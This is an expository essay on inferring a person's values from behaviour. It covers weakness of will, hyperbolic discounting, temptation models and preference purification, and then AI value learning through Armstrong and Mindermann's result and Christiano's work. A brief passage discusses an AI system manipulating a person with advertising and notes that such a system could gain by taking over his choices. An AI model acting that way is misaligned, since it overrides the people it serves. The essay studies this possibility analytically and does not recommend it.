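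He may also slide from one into the other. Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions* quotes Holton's remark that temptation often works "by corrupting one's judgement" and not simply by overcoming it. If the smell of the doughnuts leads Newman to believe that one day off won't matter, he no longer acts against his judgement, so he isn't weak-willed by Davidson's definition, though he still is by Holton's. The philosopher Alison McIntyre finds it implausible that Newman could escape a serious charge of irrationality just by making excuses to himself, and thinks it would usually be better for him to give in while admitting that he shouldn't.

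R. M. Hare denied that anybody freely acts against his own judgement. On his view, if Newman was able to refuse, he didn't really think he ought to, and was perhaps only repeating what other people would say. If Hare were right, weakness of will would not stop an observer from learning what people value from their free choices. But Michael Bratman's example of Sam is hard to explain on Hare's view. Sam is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine, although he has to be up early with a clear head. He says he isn't stupid enough to think that drinking is best, and that he is drinking anyway.

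Davidson thought weak-willed people stop short of a final verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to Hercule Poirot, who may think the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard is guilty. Newman might likewise think the reasons he has considered favour refusing, without concluding that he should refuse. An observer then couldn't treat his judgement as a settled preference, because it would only summarise those reasons. But Sam seems to have reached a verdict, so Davidson's explanation doesn't cover him.

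### A preference that reverses as a reward gets closer

Newman gave in when the doughnuts were in front of him. George Ainslie has argued that people generally discount delayed rewards in a way that makes them switch to a smaller reward when it is close. This is hyperbolic discounting, and a simple version of it is

value = reward / (1 + delay).

Suppose Ben's employer offers him either 6 hours off work on day 3 or 10 hours off on day 5.

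| Day of judgement | 6 hours on day 3 | 10 hours on day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 6/4 = 1.5 | 10/6 ≈ 1.67 |
| Day 1 | 6/3 = 2 | 10/5 = 2 |
| Day 3 | 6/1 = 6 | 10/3 ≈ 3.33 |

On day 0 Ben prefers to wait for the 10 hours. On day 1 he is indifferent, and by day 3 he values the 6 hours almost twice as much as the 10.

A constant discount rate never produces this switch. If each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, Ben compares 6γ³ with 10γ⁵ on day 0, and 6 with 10γ² on day 3. Both values have grown by the same factor, so his preference stays the same. He waits if γ is above about 0.77 and takes the 6 hours if it is below.

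Somebody with a constant γ of 0.7 would prefer the 6 hours on both days without any inconsistency, so the fact that 10 is more than 6 doesn't show that Ben really prefers 10 hours. Impatience alone isn't a mistake, so an observer who removes Ben's impatience from the calculation is deciding how patient he ought to be. The formula doesn't favour either day's preference. Ben's preferences could satisfy all the axioms on day 0 and again on day 3, because the axioms, as Ngo noted, don't forbid a utility function that changes over time. An observer could use the methods described in "Inferring preferences with explicit models of human error" to estimate Ben's discounting from his choices and still not know which day's preference to respect.

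### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

How Ben handles the switch depends on whether he expects it and whether he can stick to a plan. A naive agent chooses the plan that looks best now and assumes he will carry it out. A sophisticated agent predicts his later choices and picks the best plan he would actually carry out. A resolute agent chooses the plan that looks best now and sticks to it, even when another option later looks better.

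If Ben is naive, he plans on day 0 to wait, and then takes the 6 hours on day 3. He wouldn't give up anything to bind himself, because he sees no need. If he is sophisticated, he knows on day 0 that he will take the 6 hours unless something prevents him. He would gladly rule out that option in advance, even if he lost almost an hour of the later reward by doing so, since 9 hours on day 5 are worth 9/6 = 1.5 to him on day 0, the same as 6 hours on day 3. If he can't bind himself, he takes the 6 hours, as he would if he were naive. If he is resolute, he waits and gets all 10 hours.

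A naive, a sophisticated and a resolute Ben respond differently when someone tries to exploit him. Suppose Ben has a voucher for the 6 hours on day 3. On day 0, a colleague offers him 9.5 hours on day 5 in exchange. On day 3, she offers him 5 hours immediately for his 9.5. A naive Ben accepts both offers. On day 0, he values the 9.5 hours at 9.5/6 ≈ 1.58 and the 6 hours at 6/4 = 1.5. On day 3, he values the 9.5 hours at only 9.5/3 ≈ 3.17, which is less than 5. He ends up with 5 hours on day 3 instead of 6. A sophisticated Ben foresees that he would accept the second offer, so he keeps his original voucher. A resolute Ben accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and gets 9.5 hours.

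An observer who sees only that Ben takes the 6 hours can't tell whether he is naive, sophisticated or steadily impatient. If Ben waits for the 10 hours, the observer can't tell whether he is resolute or just patient.

It is also unclear what a resolute Ben wants on day 3. Holton discusses a smoker who wants to quit but, when someone offers her a cigarette, always wants it more than she wants to resist it. One explanation of how she could resist is that she also wants to be the sort of person who keeps resolutions. If keeping his resolution is worth more than 2.67 to Ben, then waiting is what he most wants. Another explanation is that the smoker believes she will quit for good if she resists this cigarette and never will if she doesn't, so her desire to quit counts against smoking it.

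Holton thinks neither explanation is complete, because keeping a resolution usually feels like a struggle. People who act against their inclinations also show physical signs of effort, such as a faster pulse and higher blood pressure. He argues that willpower is a separate faculty that affects what people do, alongside their desires and intentions. If Holton is right, Ben's waiting doesn't show that he most wanted to wait. An observer who inferred the strength of Ben's desires from his choices would be wrong whenever willpower changed what he did.

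### What choices between menus reveal

When a sophisticated agent pays to remove an option, he shows what he thinks of his own later choices. Such arrangements also exist in practice. One of the field's classic papers, according to Dean's *Temptation and Self Control* (2022), is a 2006 study of a savings product in the Philippines for people who wanted to commit themselves to saving.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, base a model on this kind of evidence. Suppose that in the morning Ana would rather have a vegetarian dish for lunch than a hamburger, but knows that by lunchtime she will crave the hamburger. In the morning she chooses only a restaurant, and therefore a menu. If she prefers a restaurant that serves just the vegetarian dish to one that serves both, the hamburger must tempt her. If she also prefers the restaurant that serves both to one that serves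 just hamburgers, she must expect to resist:

{vegetarian} ≻ {vegetarian, hamburger} ≻ {hamburger}.

If she expected to give in, she would be indifferent between the last two menus.

Gul and Pesendorfer assume that Ana's preferences between menus are complete and transitive and satisfy versions of continuity and independence. They add an axiom called Set Betweenness. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, then a menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B. From these assumptions they prove that the value of a menu A to her is

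U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y can each be any dish on the menu. The function u is her commitment ranking, which shows how she ranks dishes when she can commit herself to one of them. The function v measures how tempting each dish is. At lunchtime she chooses the dish with the highest u + v, and resisting costs her the difference in v between the most tempting dish and the one she eats.

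For example, let u be 5 for the vegetarian dish and 2 for the hamburger, and let v be 0 for the vegetarian dish. The table shows what each menu is worth for a mild and a strong craving.

| Menu | Hamburger has v = 2 | Hamburger has v = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian dish only | 5 − 0 = 5 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Both | 5 − 2 = 3 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Hamburger only | 4 − 2 = 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 |

With the mild craving, Ana eats the vegetarian dish, but exercising self-control lowers her utility by 2. With the strong craving, she eats the hamburger, so having a choice of dishes doesn't benefit her.

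An observer who knows the values of the menus can work out how tempting each food is. With the mild craving, adding the hamburger lowers the value of the vegetarian menu from 5 to 3, so the hamburger must be 2 more tempting than the vegetarian dish. To find out how tempting cake is, the observer can replace the hamburger with a lottery that gives a hamburger 90% of the time and cake 10% of the time. If the value of the mixed menu falls from 3 to 2.85, cake is 0.15/0.1 = 1.5 more tempting than the hamburger.

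Gul and Pesendorfer prove that, except in some extreme cases, this procedure fixes both functions up to their zero points and a shared unit. If Ana never resists temptation, u and v have separate units. Doubling v would change none of her choices, because she already chooses the most tempting dish every time. The observer could still recover both functions but couldn't compare the strength of her cravings with that of her judgements.

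This counts against premise 5. In the standard model an extra option can never make a menu worse, and Ana's departures from that model reveal her temptations. But the method works only if she foresees them. A naive agent would see no harm in the larger menu, so her choice of restaurant wouldn't reveal the craving, and she would order the hamburger anyway. Gul and Pesendorfer also exclude cases in which temptations add up, as when a menu with both hamburgers and cake is worse for Ana than a menu with either alone.

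### Whether the commitment ranking is what she values

Even if the observer can recover both u and v, that does not settle which of them represents Ana's values. The function u favours the vegetarian dish, while v favours the hamburger. When the craving is strong, u + v, which she maximises at lunchtime, also favours the hamburger.

Gul and Pesendorfer hold that Ana's preferences don't change between morning and lunchtime. Her morning preferences between menus already allow for the craving, so she is unambiguously better off if the restaurant stops serving hamburgers. They contrast this with an approach that the economist Robert Strotz introduced in 1955, in which the morning Ana and the lunchtime Ana have different preferences. Removing the hamburger then helps one and harms the other, so nobody can say that Ana is better off overall. If she always gives in to temptation, the two accounts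 predict the same behaviour, so her choices couldn't show which is right.

The same disagreement arises about Ben. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, show that in finite settings their model can account for all the behaviour that other economists explain by inconsistency over time. Ben's switch from 10 hours to 6 is therefore consistent with either stable preferences and a temptation or changing preferences.

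A person's calm judgement can be mistaken, although it often seems obvious that it should count. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly shows this with the example of Emily, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. Emily has always thought she should finish her doctorate in chemistry, but she is increasingly restless and sad, and her talents don't suit the work. One day she quits on impulse, against her better judgement. Arpaly thinks quitting was rational because it fits more of Emily's beliefs and desires than staying does.

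Suppose Emily had earlier signed a contract that made it impossible to quit. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, quitting would have a low u and a high v, and the contract would make her better off. If Arpaly is right, the contract would trap her in a life that mostly conflicts with what she cares about. Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily's reasoning is faulty as long as she acts against her own conclusion, however well things turn out. They may be right, but the conflict between her conclusion and her action doesn't show which better reflects her values. Gul and Pesendorfer's theorem makes both rankings determinate, but the observer still has to assume that the commitment ranking is the one that counts.

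### Preferences that survive a change of context

Behavioural economists face a similar problem when people's choices depend on something that seems irrelevant. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment in which workers chose a free snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, to be delivered a week later. Whatever the delivery time, workers who chose late in the afternoon were more likely to pick something unhealthy than workers who chose soon after lunch. They were probably hungrier in the afternoon, but that is hardly a reason to want a different snack next week. But it is not obvious whether the mistake was choosing the apple or choosing the Mars bar.

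Many economists respond by trying to work out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. This is sometimes easy, as with households choosing between energy suppliers that offer exactly the same product. Households often fail to buy from the cheapest one, and Infante and colleagues accept that these households would rather pay less. So premise 5 is false as a general rule, because people can choose inconsistently even when it is clear what they want. But the energy case is easy because which tariff is cheapest doesn't depend on what the customer thinks, and there is no similar fact by which to rank an apple against a Mars bar.

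The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious criterion for such cases. As Infante and colleagues describe it, a planner should respect a person's choice between two things if the choice stays the same under all conditions the planner considers irrelevant, such as the time of day. If the choice varies, the planner has to accept the ambiguity.

An experiment with coffee mugs shows how much ambiguity can remain. Students who could choose between a mug and a sum of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given the mug and then offered money for it valued it at a median of $7.12. Suppose one student would have given both answers, depending on how the experimenters asked. By Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, the mug is better for her than $3 and worse than $8, but the criterion doesn't rank it against $5. She is like Ana when the value of a week in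 the city could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest narrowing the gap by discarding choices that a person makes when something impairs her attention, her reasoning or her ability to do what she wants. Somebody then has to decide what counts as an impairment. If hunger distorts a worker's idea of what she will want next week, only her choice after lunch counts, and the apple is better for her. But a full stomach may prevent her from imagining hunger, in which case the Mars bar is better. The criterion doesn't settle Ben's case either. If the date of his choice is irrelevant, 6 hours and 10 hours remain unranked, but if the closeness of a reward impairs his reasoning, 10 hours is better.

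Other economists assume that consistent preferences exist and try to calculate them. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They would fit those answers with prospect theory, a model in which people distort probabilities and give extra weight to losses. They would then remove both effects and let the doctor choose by the expected utilities that remain. This gives the doctor a definite answer, but the answer depends on assuming that the patient's aversion to losses is a bias rather than something the patient cares about.

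### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a human being as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, which the shell distorts before they affect the person's behaviour. They know of no psychological theory that supports such an agent. Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking, but reflective thinking evolved later and seems mainly to assist the automatic kind. There is no obvious reason to expect reflective thinking to produce a complete set of consistent preferences on its own.

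They develop the objection with the example of Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all the information ever published. If SuperReasoner concluded that fruit was better, he would take it wherever it stood. But he might know everything about the pleasure of eating cake and the health benefits of fruit, and still find that neither was better overall. He would then feel Joe's inclination towards the food at the front, and could follow it without breaking any rule of reasoning. In that case, removing Joe's errors would leave his choices as dependent on the display as before.

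If a rational agent must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily, and it would be strange to say that Joe had held that preference all along. Consistency alone wouldn't determine which ranking to adopt. People with the preferences that Allais described face the same difficulty, because they can satisfy the independence axiom by giving up either their preference for the certain $2,400 or their preference for the riskier $2,500. SuperReasoner resembles an idealised person, and "Whether an idealised person has a single set of values" considers what further reflection might add.

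*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* classifies proposals like these by how they infer a person's welfare from her behaviour. Some theorists require that her welfare not depend on context, and others that it follow her own choices as a consumer. The two requirements conflict in Joe's case, because his choice depends on what is at the front of the counter.

### Beck's reply from structural rationality

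Hausman replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent. He describes a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for her and regrets every one. She sometimes prefers cake to fruit, but he thinks it uncontroversial that she would prefer fruit if she were fully rational. Infante and colleagues answered him in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), and the two sides reached a deadlock over whether his example implicitly relies on an inner agent.

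In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2022) tries to break the deadlock by distinguishing procedural from structural rationality. A person is procedurally rational if she forms her attitudes by reasoning correctly. She is structurally rational if her attitudes fit together, however she came to have them. Purification requires an inner agent only if purified preferences have to come from reasoning that already takes place inside the person. Beck instead defines them as the preferences the person would have if she were structurally rational and her attitudes were otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones.

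In Hausman's example, the woman intends to stay healthy, believes that she must choose fruit over cake to do so, and believes that the choice is up to her. Structural rationality requires anyone with these three attitudes to intend to choose fruit, but she intends to choose cake. If we replace that one intention with the intention to choose fruit, her attitudes become coherent, and fruit is her purified preference.

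However, her attitudes would also fit together if she stopped intending to stay healthy. This too is a single change, and it makes cake her purified preference. Beck points out that giving up on her health might conflict with many of her other attitudes. If she goes running, takes medicine and has regular check-ups for the sake of her health, changing her mind about the cake disturbs far fewer of her attitudes. Someone whose concern for her health had no such connections might have two purified versions equally close to her, and Beck accepts that this can happen often.

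He uses other evidence to break the tie. He treats preferences as evidence of what is good for a person, so he can add the familiar point that health is generally good for people and conclude that fruit is better for her. This is a reasonable way to decide what would benefit her, but it doesn't show what she herself values, because the point about health would support fruit just as strongly for someone who didn't care about her health.

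Beck also leaves closeness partly to intuition. Suppose someone has five attitudes that form a consistent group of three and a consistent group of two. Keeping the three looks like the smaller change, but the other two might include her deepest commitments. He expects such cases to be rare, because the rules of structural rationality usually leave a choice only between attitudes of the same type, such as two intentions. A person's purified preference can also change over time. If eating her next slice leads the woman to accept eating cake, her attitudes may become consistent, and her purified preference then switches from fruit to cake.

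Beck's account is of little help with Ben's case so far, because philosophers have mostly worked out how a person's attitudes should fit together at one time. They have done much less work on how his preferences on day 0 should fit with those on day 3. Even for the woman with the cake, Beck needs to know her intentions, beliefs and regrets before he can look for the closest consistent version of her. An observer who had seen only what she eats would first have to infer them from that.

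## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

Suppose an observer has watched Newman, the dieter, long enough to predict his every choice. He buys carrots and walks past the doughnuts in the supermarket, but he takes a doughnut from an open box at the office. She would probably conclude that he wants to eat healthily and sometimes gives in to temptation. That is plausible, but she couldn't have learned it from his behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the same behaviour fits every possible goal, and they argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

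### Every goal fits every policy

In their model, a planner p turns any reward function R, with values from −1 to 1, into a policy π, so the planner contains all of a person's skill, bias and weakness. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with π if

p(R) = π.

The observer already knows π, so all she has left to do is split it into a planner and a reward function.

Behaviour alone can't separate an agent's goals from its errors, because any policy π is compatible with any reward function R under some planner, meaning a function from reward functions to policies. For example, if the planner p returns π for every reward function, then p(R) = π. The same behaviour is therefore compatible with a love of carrots, a hatred of carrots or a passion for stamp collecting. Observing π rules out planners that could never produce it, but it doesn't rule out any reward function.

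The same gap appears if the observer reasons with probabilities. To work out how likely Newman's policy would be if he had the reward function R, she has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p).

The observer can't learn P(p), the probability she gives each planner beforehand, from the agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. They use "normative assumptions" for the assumptions about goals and errors that an observer needs but can't get from observation.

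Varying the experiment doesn't remove this ambiguity. Amin and Singh's experimenter could narrow down an optimal mouse's rewards by moving the walls of its maze. But a planner specifies behaviour in every maze, and the planner in the proof simply returns whatever the mouse does in each one.

### What a wrong guess could cost

Suppose an assistant chooses Newman's snack on each of ten days. Either carrots are worth 1 to him and doughnuts −1, or the reverse. If the assistant always picks carrots and he prefers doughnuts, he gets −10 when he could have had 10. The shortfall of 20 is called regret. If the assistant alternates, he gets 0 either way, and the regret is 10.

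No plan can guarantee a regret below 10. More generally, let α be the assistant's policy and Reg(α, R) its regret if the true reward function is R. Then

max over R of Reg(α, R) ≥ ½ · max over α′ and R of Reg(α′, R),

so in the worst case, any policy does at least half as badly as the worst possible policy. To see why, suppose α earns a total of V under R. It then earns −V under −R. If M and m are the highest and lowest totals anybody could earn under R, the highest total under −R is −m. The regrets are M − V and −m + V, which add up to M − m, so one of them must be at least half of that. M − m is also the largest regret possible under R, and choosing the R that makes it as large as possible gives the result.

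Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had proved this bound for a robot whose reward signal may be faulty. If the signal is high in the shower, the robot can't tell whether showers are good or the signal is wrong there. It could bake cakes instead, but would have the same doubt about cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann treat human behaviour as a similarly corrupted signal of what humans want. The bound doesn't require every reward function to be possible. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two states, only one of which is rewarded. The best an agent can do without knowing which is to alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value.

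The same model applies to manipulation. Suppose an AI system floods Newman with advertising until he buys doughnuts in the supermarket too. His behaviour could mean that he is rational and now wants doughnuts, or that he still wants carrots and the advertising has overridden his planner. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting a person in a situation where his behaviour serves his reward function badly, which fits the second interpretation. They add that a system maximising an irrational person's reward would gain by taking over his choices, even if only to make him pursue the same reward rationally.

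### Five accounts of Newman

Newman's policy has only two situations and two actions, so we can write out planner-reward pairs in full. Each row below gives the rewards for carrots and for a doughnut in both situations, followed by a planner.

| Account | Shop (carrots, doughnut) | Office (carrots, doughnut) | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Picks the higher reward in the shop and the lower one at the office |
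| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Picks carrots in the shop and a doughnut at the office, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Always picks the higher reward |
| Reversed greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Always picks the lower reward |
| Reversed ordinary | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Picks the lower reward in the shop and the higher one at the office |

Under all five pairs, Newman chooses carrots in the shop and a doughnut at the office. The indifferent, greedy and reversed greedy pairs are called degenerate because anyone could construct them from his policy alone. The greedy pair rewards him for whatever he does, like the function that made Shah's twitching robot a perfect maximiser.

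How an assistant should help Newman depends on which account it accepts. On the ordinary account, it should hide the doughnuts at the office. On the greedy account, it should leave the box where it is, since nothing he does could be a mistake. On the indifferent account, it has no reason to do anything. On the reversed greedy account, it should swap both of his choices. On the reversed ordinary account, it should give him doughnuts everywhere.

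### Why simplicity doesn't choose between them

Scientists normally prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes something, is one way to measure simplicity precisely. The planner in the ordinary account looks natural and the other planners look contrived, so one might expect their programs to be longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate pairs are at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. A program for any compatible pair can produce π by running its planner on its reward function. A few more lines can set all the rewards to zero and add a planner that always returns π, which gives the indifferent pair. A few different lines can assign a reward of 1 to whatever π does and add a planner that picks the action with the highest reward, which gives the greedy pair. Two minus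 signs turn that into the reversed greedy pair. If these additions never take more than c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair. For example, if the shortest takes a million bits and c is 500, none of the degenerate pairs takes more than 1,000,500 bits.

The same reasoning applies to an account and its reverse. If −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, then

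(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Reversing a pair twice restores the original, so the two can't differ in length by more than c bits in either direction.

These lengths depend on the programming language. A language could be designed to express the ordinary account in a single character and make every other account enormously long. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable only if it never needs more than c extra bits to convert a compatible pair into a degenerate pair or its own reverse. The proof is easy given this definition, so the result depends mostly on the claim that ordinary languages have a small c. This seems right, since finding the highest reward takes only a short loop, but there is no generally accepted standard for which languages are reasonable.

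A difference of c bits still favours the shorter account, because the usual simplicity prior halves an account's probability for each extra bit. A difference of 10 bits would favour it by about 1,000 to 1. But the shorter account might be the wrong one, because which account is shorter can depend on the programming language, and the design of a language is hardly evidence of whether Newman likes carrots. For example, a language with a built-in instruction for finding the largest number could favour an account on which people pursue rewards, while a language that only had an instruction for finding the smallest could favour the reverse.

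They prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest and that an account and its reverse are about equally long, but they only conjecture that the account people would endorse is considerably longer. One of their reasons is that such an account must include the size of every error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as an error also vary between cultures and between people, and some participants in a study of Allais's choices changed their minds after hearing an argument. An account of Newman's errors would therefore contain information about whoever wrote it. Finally, people have looked for a simple way to infer goals from behaviour for a very long time without finding one.

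These reasons aren't conclusive. Newman's policy is complicated too, so it isn't enough to show that the ordinary account is complicated. The conjecture depends on whether a short program could compute his errors from his policy. If it could, the ordinary account might be as short as the degenerate ones, or even the shortest of all. A draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper assumed that the errors would be complex even given the policy. One reviewer objected that they hadn't justified this, but found their reply convincing. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't reliably distinguish the ordinary account from its reverse.

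Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If we count running time as well as length, the indifferent pair still does well, because it takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, whose rewards are all zero, and limiting the planner alone doesn't exclude the greedy pair. A pair that combines the two, using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in others, could meet a requirement that the planner and the reward function be about equally complex.

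Two accounts of a person can predict the same behaviour but call for opposite treatment. One commenter gives the example of an AI system that treats drinking coffee as a mistake because the person would rather manage without it. Another system could treat not taking heroin as a mistake because people who try heroin act as though they want more. Physicists can usually ignore this kind of ambiguity. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a hypothetical theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly where general relativity predicts, and an engineer could use either theory to build the same satellite.

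### What this means for an ideal agent

A mouse that always moves to the right-hand room and stays there may want to be in that room and always do what is best by its own standards. It may instead hate that room more than any other and always do what is worst by its own standards. The second account reverses both the planner and the reward function of the first, so both predict the same behaviour in any maze.

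Both explanations of the mouse's behaviour also imply that its choices are consistent. An agent that always minimises the expected value of u maximises the expected value of −u, so its choices satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. With enough data, an observer could establish from behaviour that the mouse is consistent, but not that it makes no errors, and an ideal agent must meet both conditions. Ng and Russell assumed that behaviour was optimal when they inferred rewards from it. Premise 4, that an observer can recover what an ideal agent values, therefore needs the same assumption.

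The ideal agent keeps part of its advantage, because the observer can assume less about it than about Newman and learn as much. Once she assumes that the mouse makes no errors, she knows its whole planner, and only the ambiguities of optimal behaviour remain, such as potential shaping. If she makes a similarly short assumption about Newman, such as that he usually does what is best, she still can't tell whether his mistake is the carrots or the doughnut.

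Simplicity also helps more if an ideal agent has a simple goal. For the mouse, "Take the best route to the cheese" is far shorter than a list of moves for a million mazes, so the true account is probably close to the shortest. If the conjecture is right, the true account of a human is not close to the shortest. The degenerate pairs and the reversed account are also close to the shortest for the mouse. We can discard the reversed account if we assume that a capable agent tends to get what it wants, which is a reasonable assumption but still a normative one.

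### Christiano on modelling mistakes

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that describing human errors is the main difficulty in inferring human goals. To simplify the task, he assumes unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and he seeks only a sensible approximation to what that person wants. He calls this "the easy goal inference problem" and considers it wide open, even for a person who makes fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

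Better predictions of behaviour wouldn't separate goals from errors. A perfect model of Newman would predict every doughnut he takes. To choose better than he does, an AI system would have to identify which of his choices to discard, so Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". Machine learning usually selects models for their accuracy, but all planner-reward pairs compatible with his behaviour are equally accurate.

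Christiano expects that describing how humans depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be no easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. He also doubts that there is a good answer to what a perfect version of a human would do. He thinks any principled answer to what the brain optimises would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not the answer people are looking for.

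He accepts that simple error models work in narrow settings, such as driving from one place to another, where people are close to rational. He doesn't expect them to work for designing a city or running a company. Progress in cognitive science might settle the general question, but he thinks it is much more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined. In that case, human values would be indeterminate as well as hard to identify.

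### Assuming more than simplicity

Researchers can also start with stronger assumptions about people. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes ways of learning a person's planner from data. No data can distinguish maximising a reward from minimising its opposite, so these methods either start from a near-optimal planner or use some tasks where the researchers already know the rewards.

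*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies someone who is still learning to act well. It assumes either that her average regret shrinks towards zero or that her choices approach those of a Boltzmann-rational agent. Under these assumptions, it proves guarantees for some methods of inferring her rewards and shows that other guarantees are impossible. It is plausible that people get better with practice at achieving what they want, but their behaviour alone cannot establish this. A novice chess player's improving results are also compatible with her wanting to lose and getting steadily worse at losing.

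A different proposal is to use the connections between a person's values. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, notes that he has never met the cousin of Emmanuel Macron, the French president, but is confident that this cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He infers this from more basic values, such as health. In his model, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth

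0.05 × (−10) − 0.2 × (−10) = 1.5

to her, even if she doesn't value it for itself.

This could help an observer predict Miriam's attitude to things she has never encountered. Prior knowledge can also expose mistakes. If Ben hates anchovies but picks up a can of them, he probably thought it was tuna. But de Font-Reaulx's formula works equally well with the values reversed. If Miriam valued the flu at 10, being vaccinated would be worth −1.5 to her, and she would still go to the clinic if her planner always chose what she valued least. The observer can exclude this account only by assuming that people generally act to get what they want.

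### What people assume about one another

People routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share normative assumptions not learned from observation.

Armstrong illustrates this with a poker hand in *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*. Alice has a full house of kings and tens, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat her. Bob has been betting confidently. If Alice calls, which means matching his bet so that they compare cards, she may think she has the better hand and want money, or she may think Bob has the tens and want to attract him by letting him win. Her call doesn't reveal her belief or her preference, only that the two fit together.

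It seems we could tell whether Alice loves Bob or only wants his money by watching how she responds when he flirts with her, or what she tells her closest friends. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong argues that this works because we already assume she thinks roughly as other humans do. An agent could love Bob and yet behave in every situation exactly like a woman who only wants his money, but we dismiss that possibility because such an agent would hardly be human. Armstrong therefore thinks that learning human values may be impossible in theory but feasible in practice, if researchers can extract the assumptions people already make about one another.

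A commenter objected that finding these assumptions is no easier than finding the values themselves, since behaviour doesn't directly reveal either. People can also misjudge one another, so a system that had learned how one person interprets another would inherit that person's mistakes unless it also learned the limits of that person's judgement. Armstrong agreed that finding the assumptions was no easier, but didn't think either task was impossible.

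Even if Newman tells us that he regrets the doughnut, an observer who considers every planner could treat his statement as something he says for effect, like a dishonest politician's speech. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes how a few normative assumptions might overcome this problem. Researchers would label some examples of preferences and biases for an AI system. If those examples gave it roughly the right idea of a preference, it could learn much more from psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels, because it would know how to interpret them.

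In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, a few examples aren't enough because human preferences and biases don't form separate categories. Disgust, for instance, seems to contribute to moral views about purity, and he has argued that the effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay is formally very close to a taste. The system would then misclassify new cases, and greater intelligence wouldn't help. Armstrong doesn't claim to know which scenario is right.

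Another suggestion, from a commenter on his post, is to compare what people do with what they approve of. For example, people discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences. If someone's values are the same when he acts and when he judges an action, any difference between what he does and what he approves of must come from bias. This comparison could reduce the number of examples researchers have to label, but it can't detect a bias that affects actions and judgments equally. Ben, who preferred different amounts of time off on different days, may also be a counterexample to the assumption that values stay the same between acting and judging.

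### Looking inside the agent

The theorem applies to an observer who knows only the policy. An observer who can also see how the agent works has more evidence about its goals. Suppose one program estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above 50%. Another estimates her chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below 50%. Both programs call on this hand, but the first seems to be trying to win and the second to lose.

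This interpretation depends on what the numbers inside the programs mean. *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* asks why we should regard a number calculated from Bob's manner as an estimate of who has the better cards. Perhaps Alice thinks he is bluffing and takes his confidence as a sign of a weak hand. The interpretation would be better supported if the program corrected the number after each hand based on the cards Bob turned out to hold.

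The same post also considers an error, using the word game Codenames. Bob says "aquatic" to make Alice choose "dolphin", but her model of how he associates words is so bad that she chooses "New York", and each new clue makes the model less accurate. If this part of her program belongs to a larger model that she uses whenever she sees Bob or thinks about him, it is more reasonable to say that she is trying to understand him and failing. Taken alone, the same part might look like a way of losing on purpose. Internal structure can therefore help separate goals from errors, although the observer still has to decide which connections make something a model of Bob. *An algorithm with preferences* makes the same distinction more generally, saying that an algorithm is what an entity is, while what it wants is an interpretation of its behaviour and perhaps of the algorithm too.

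### Partial preferences in mental models

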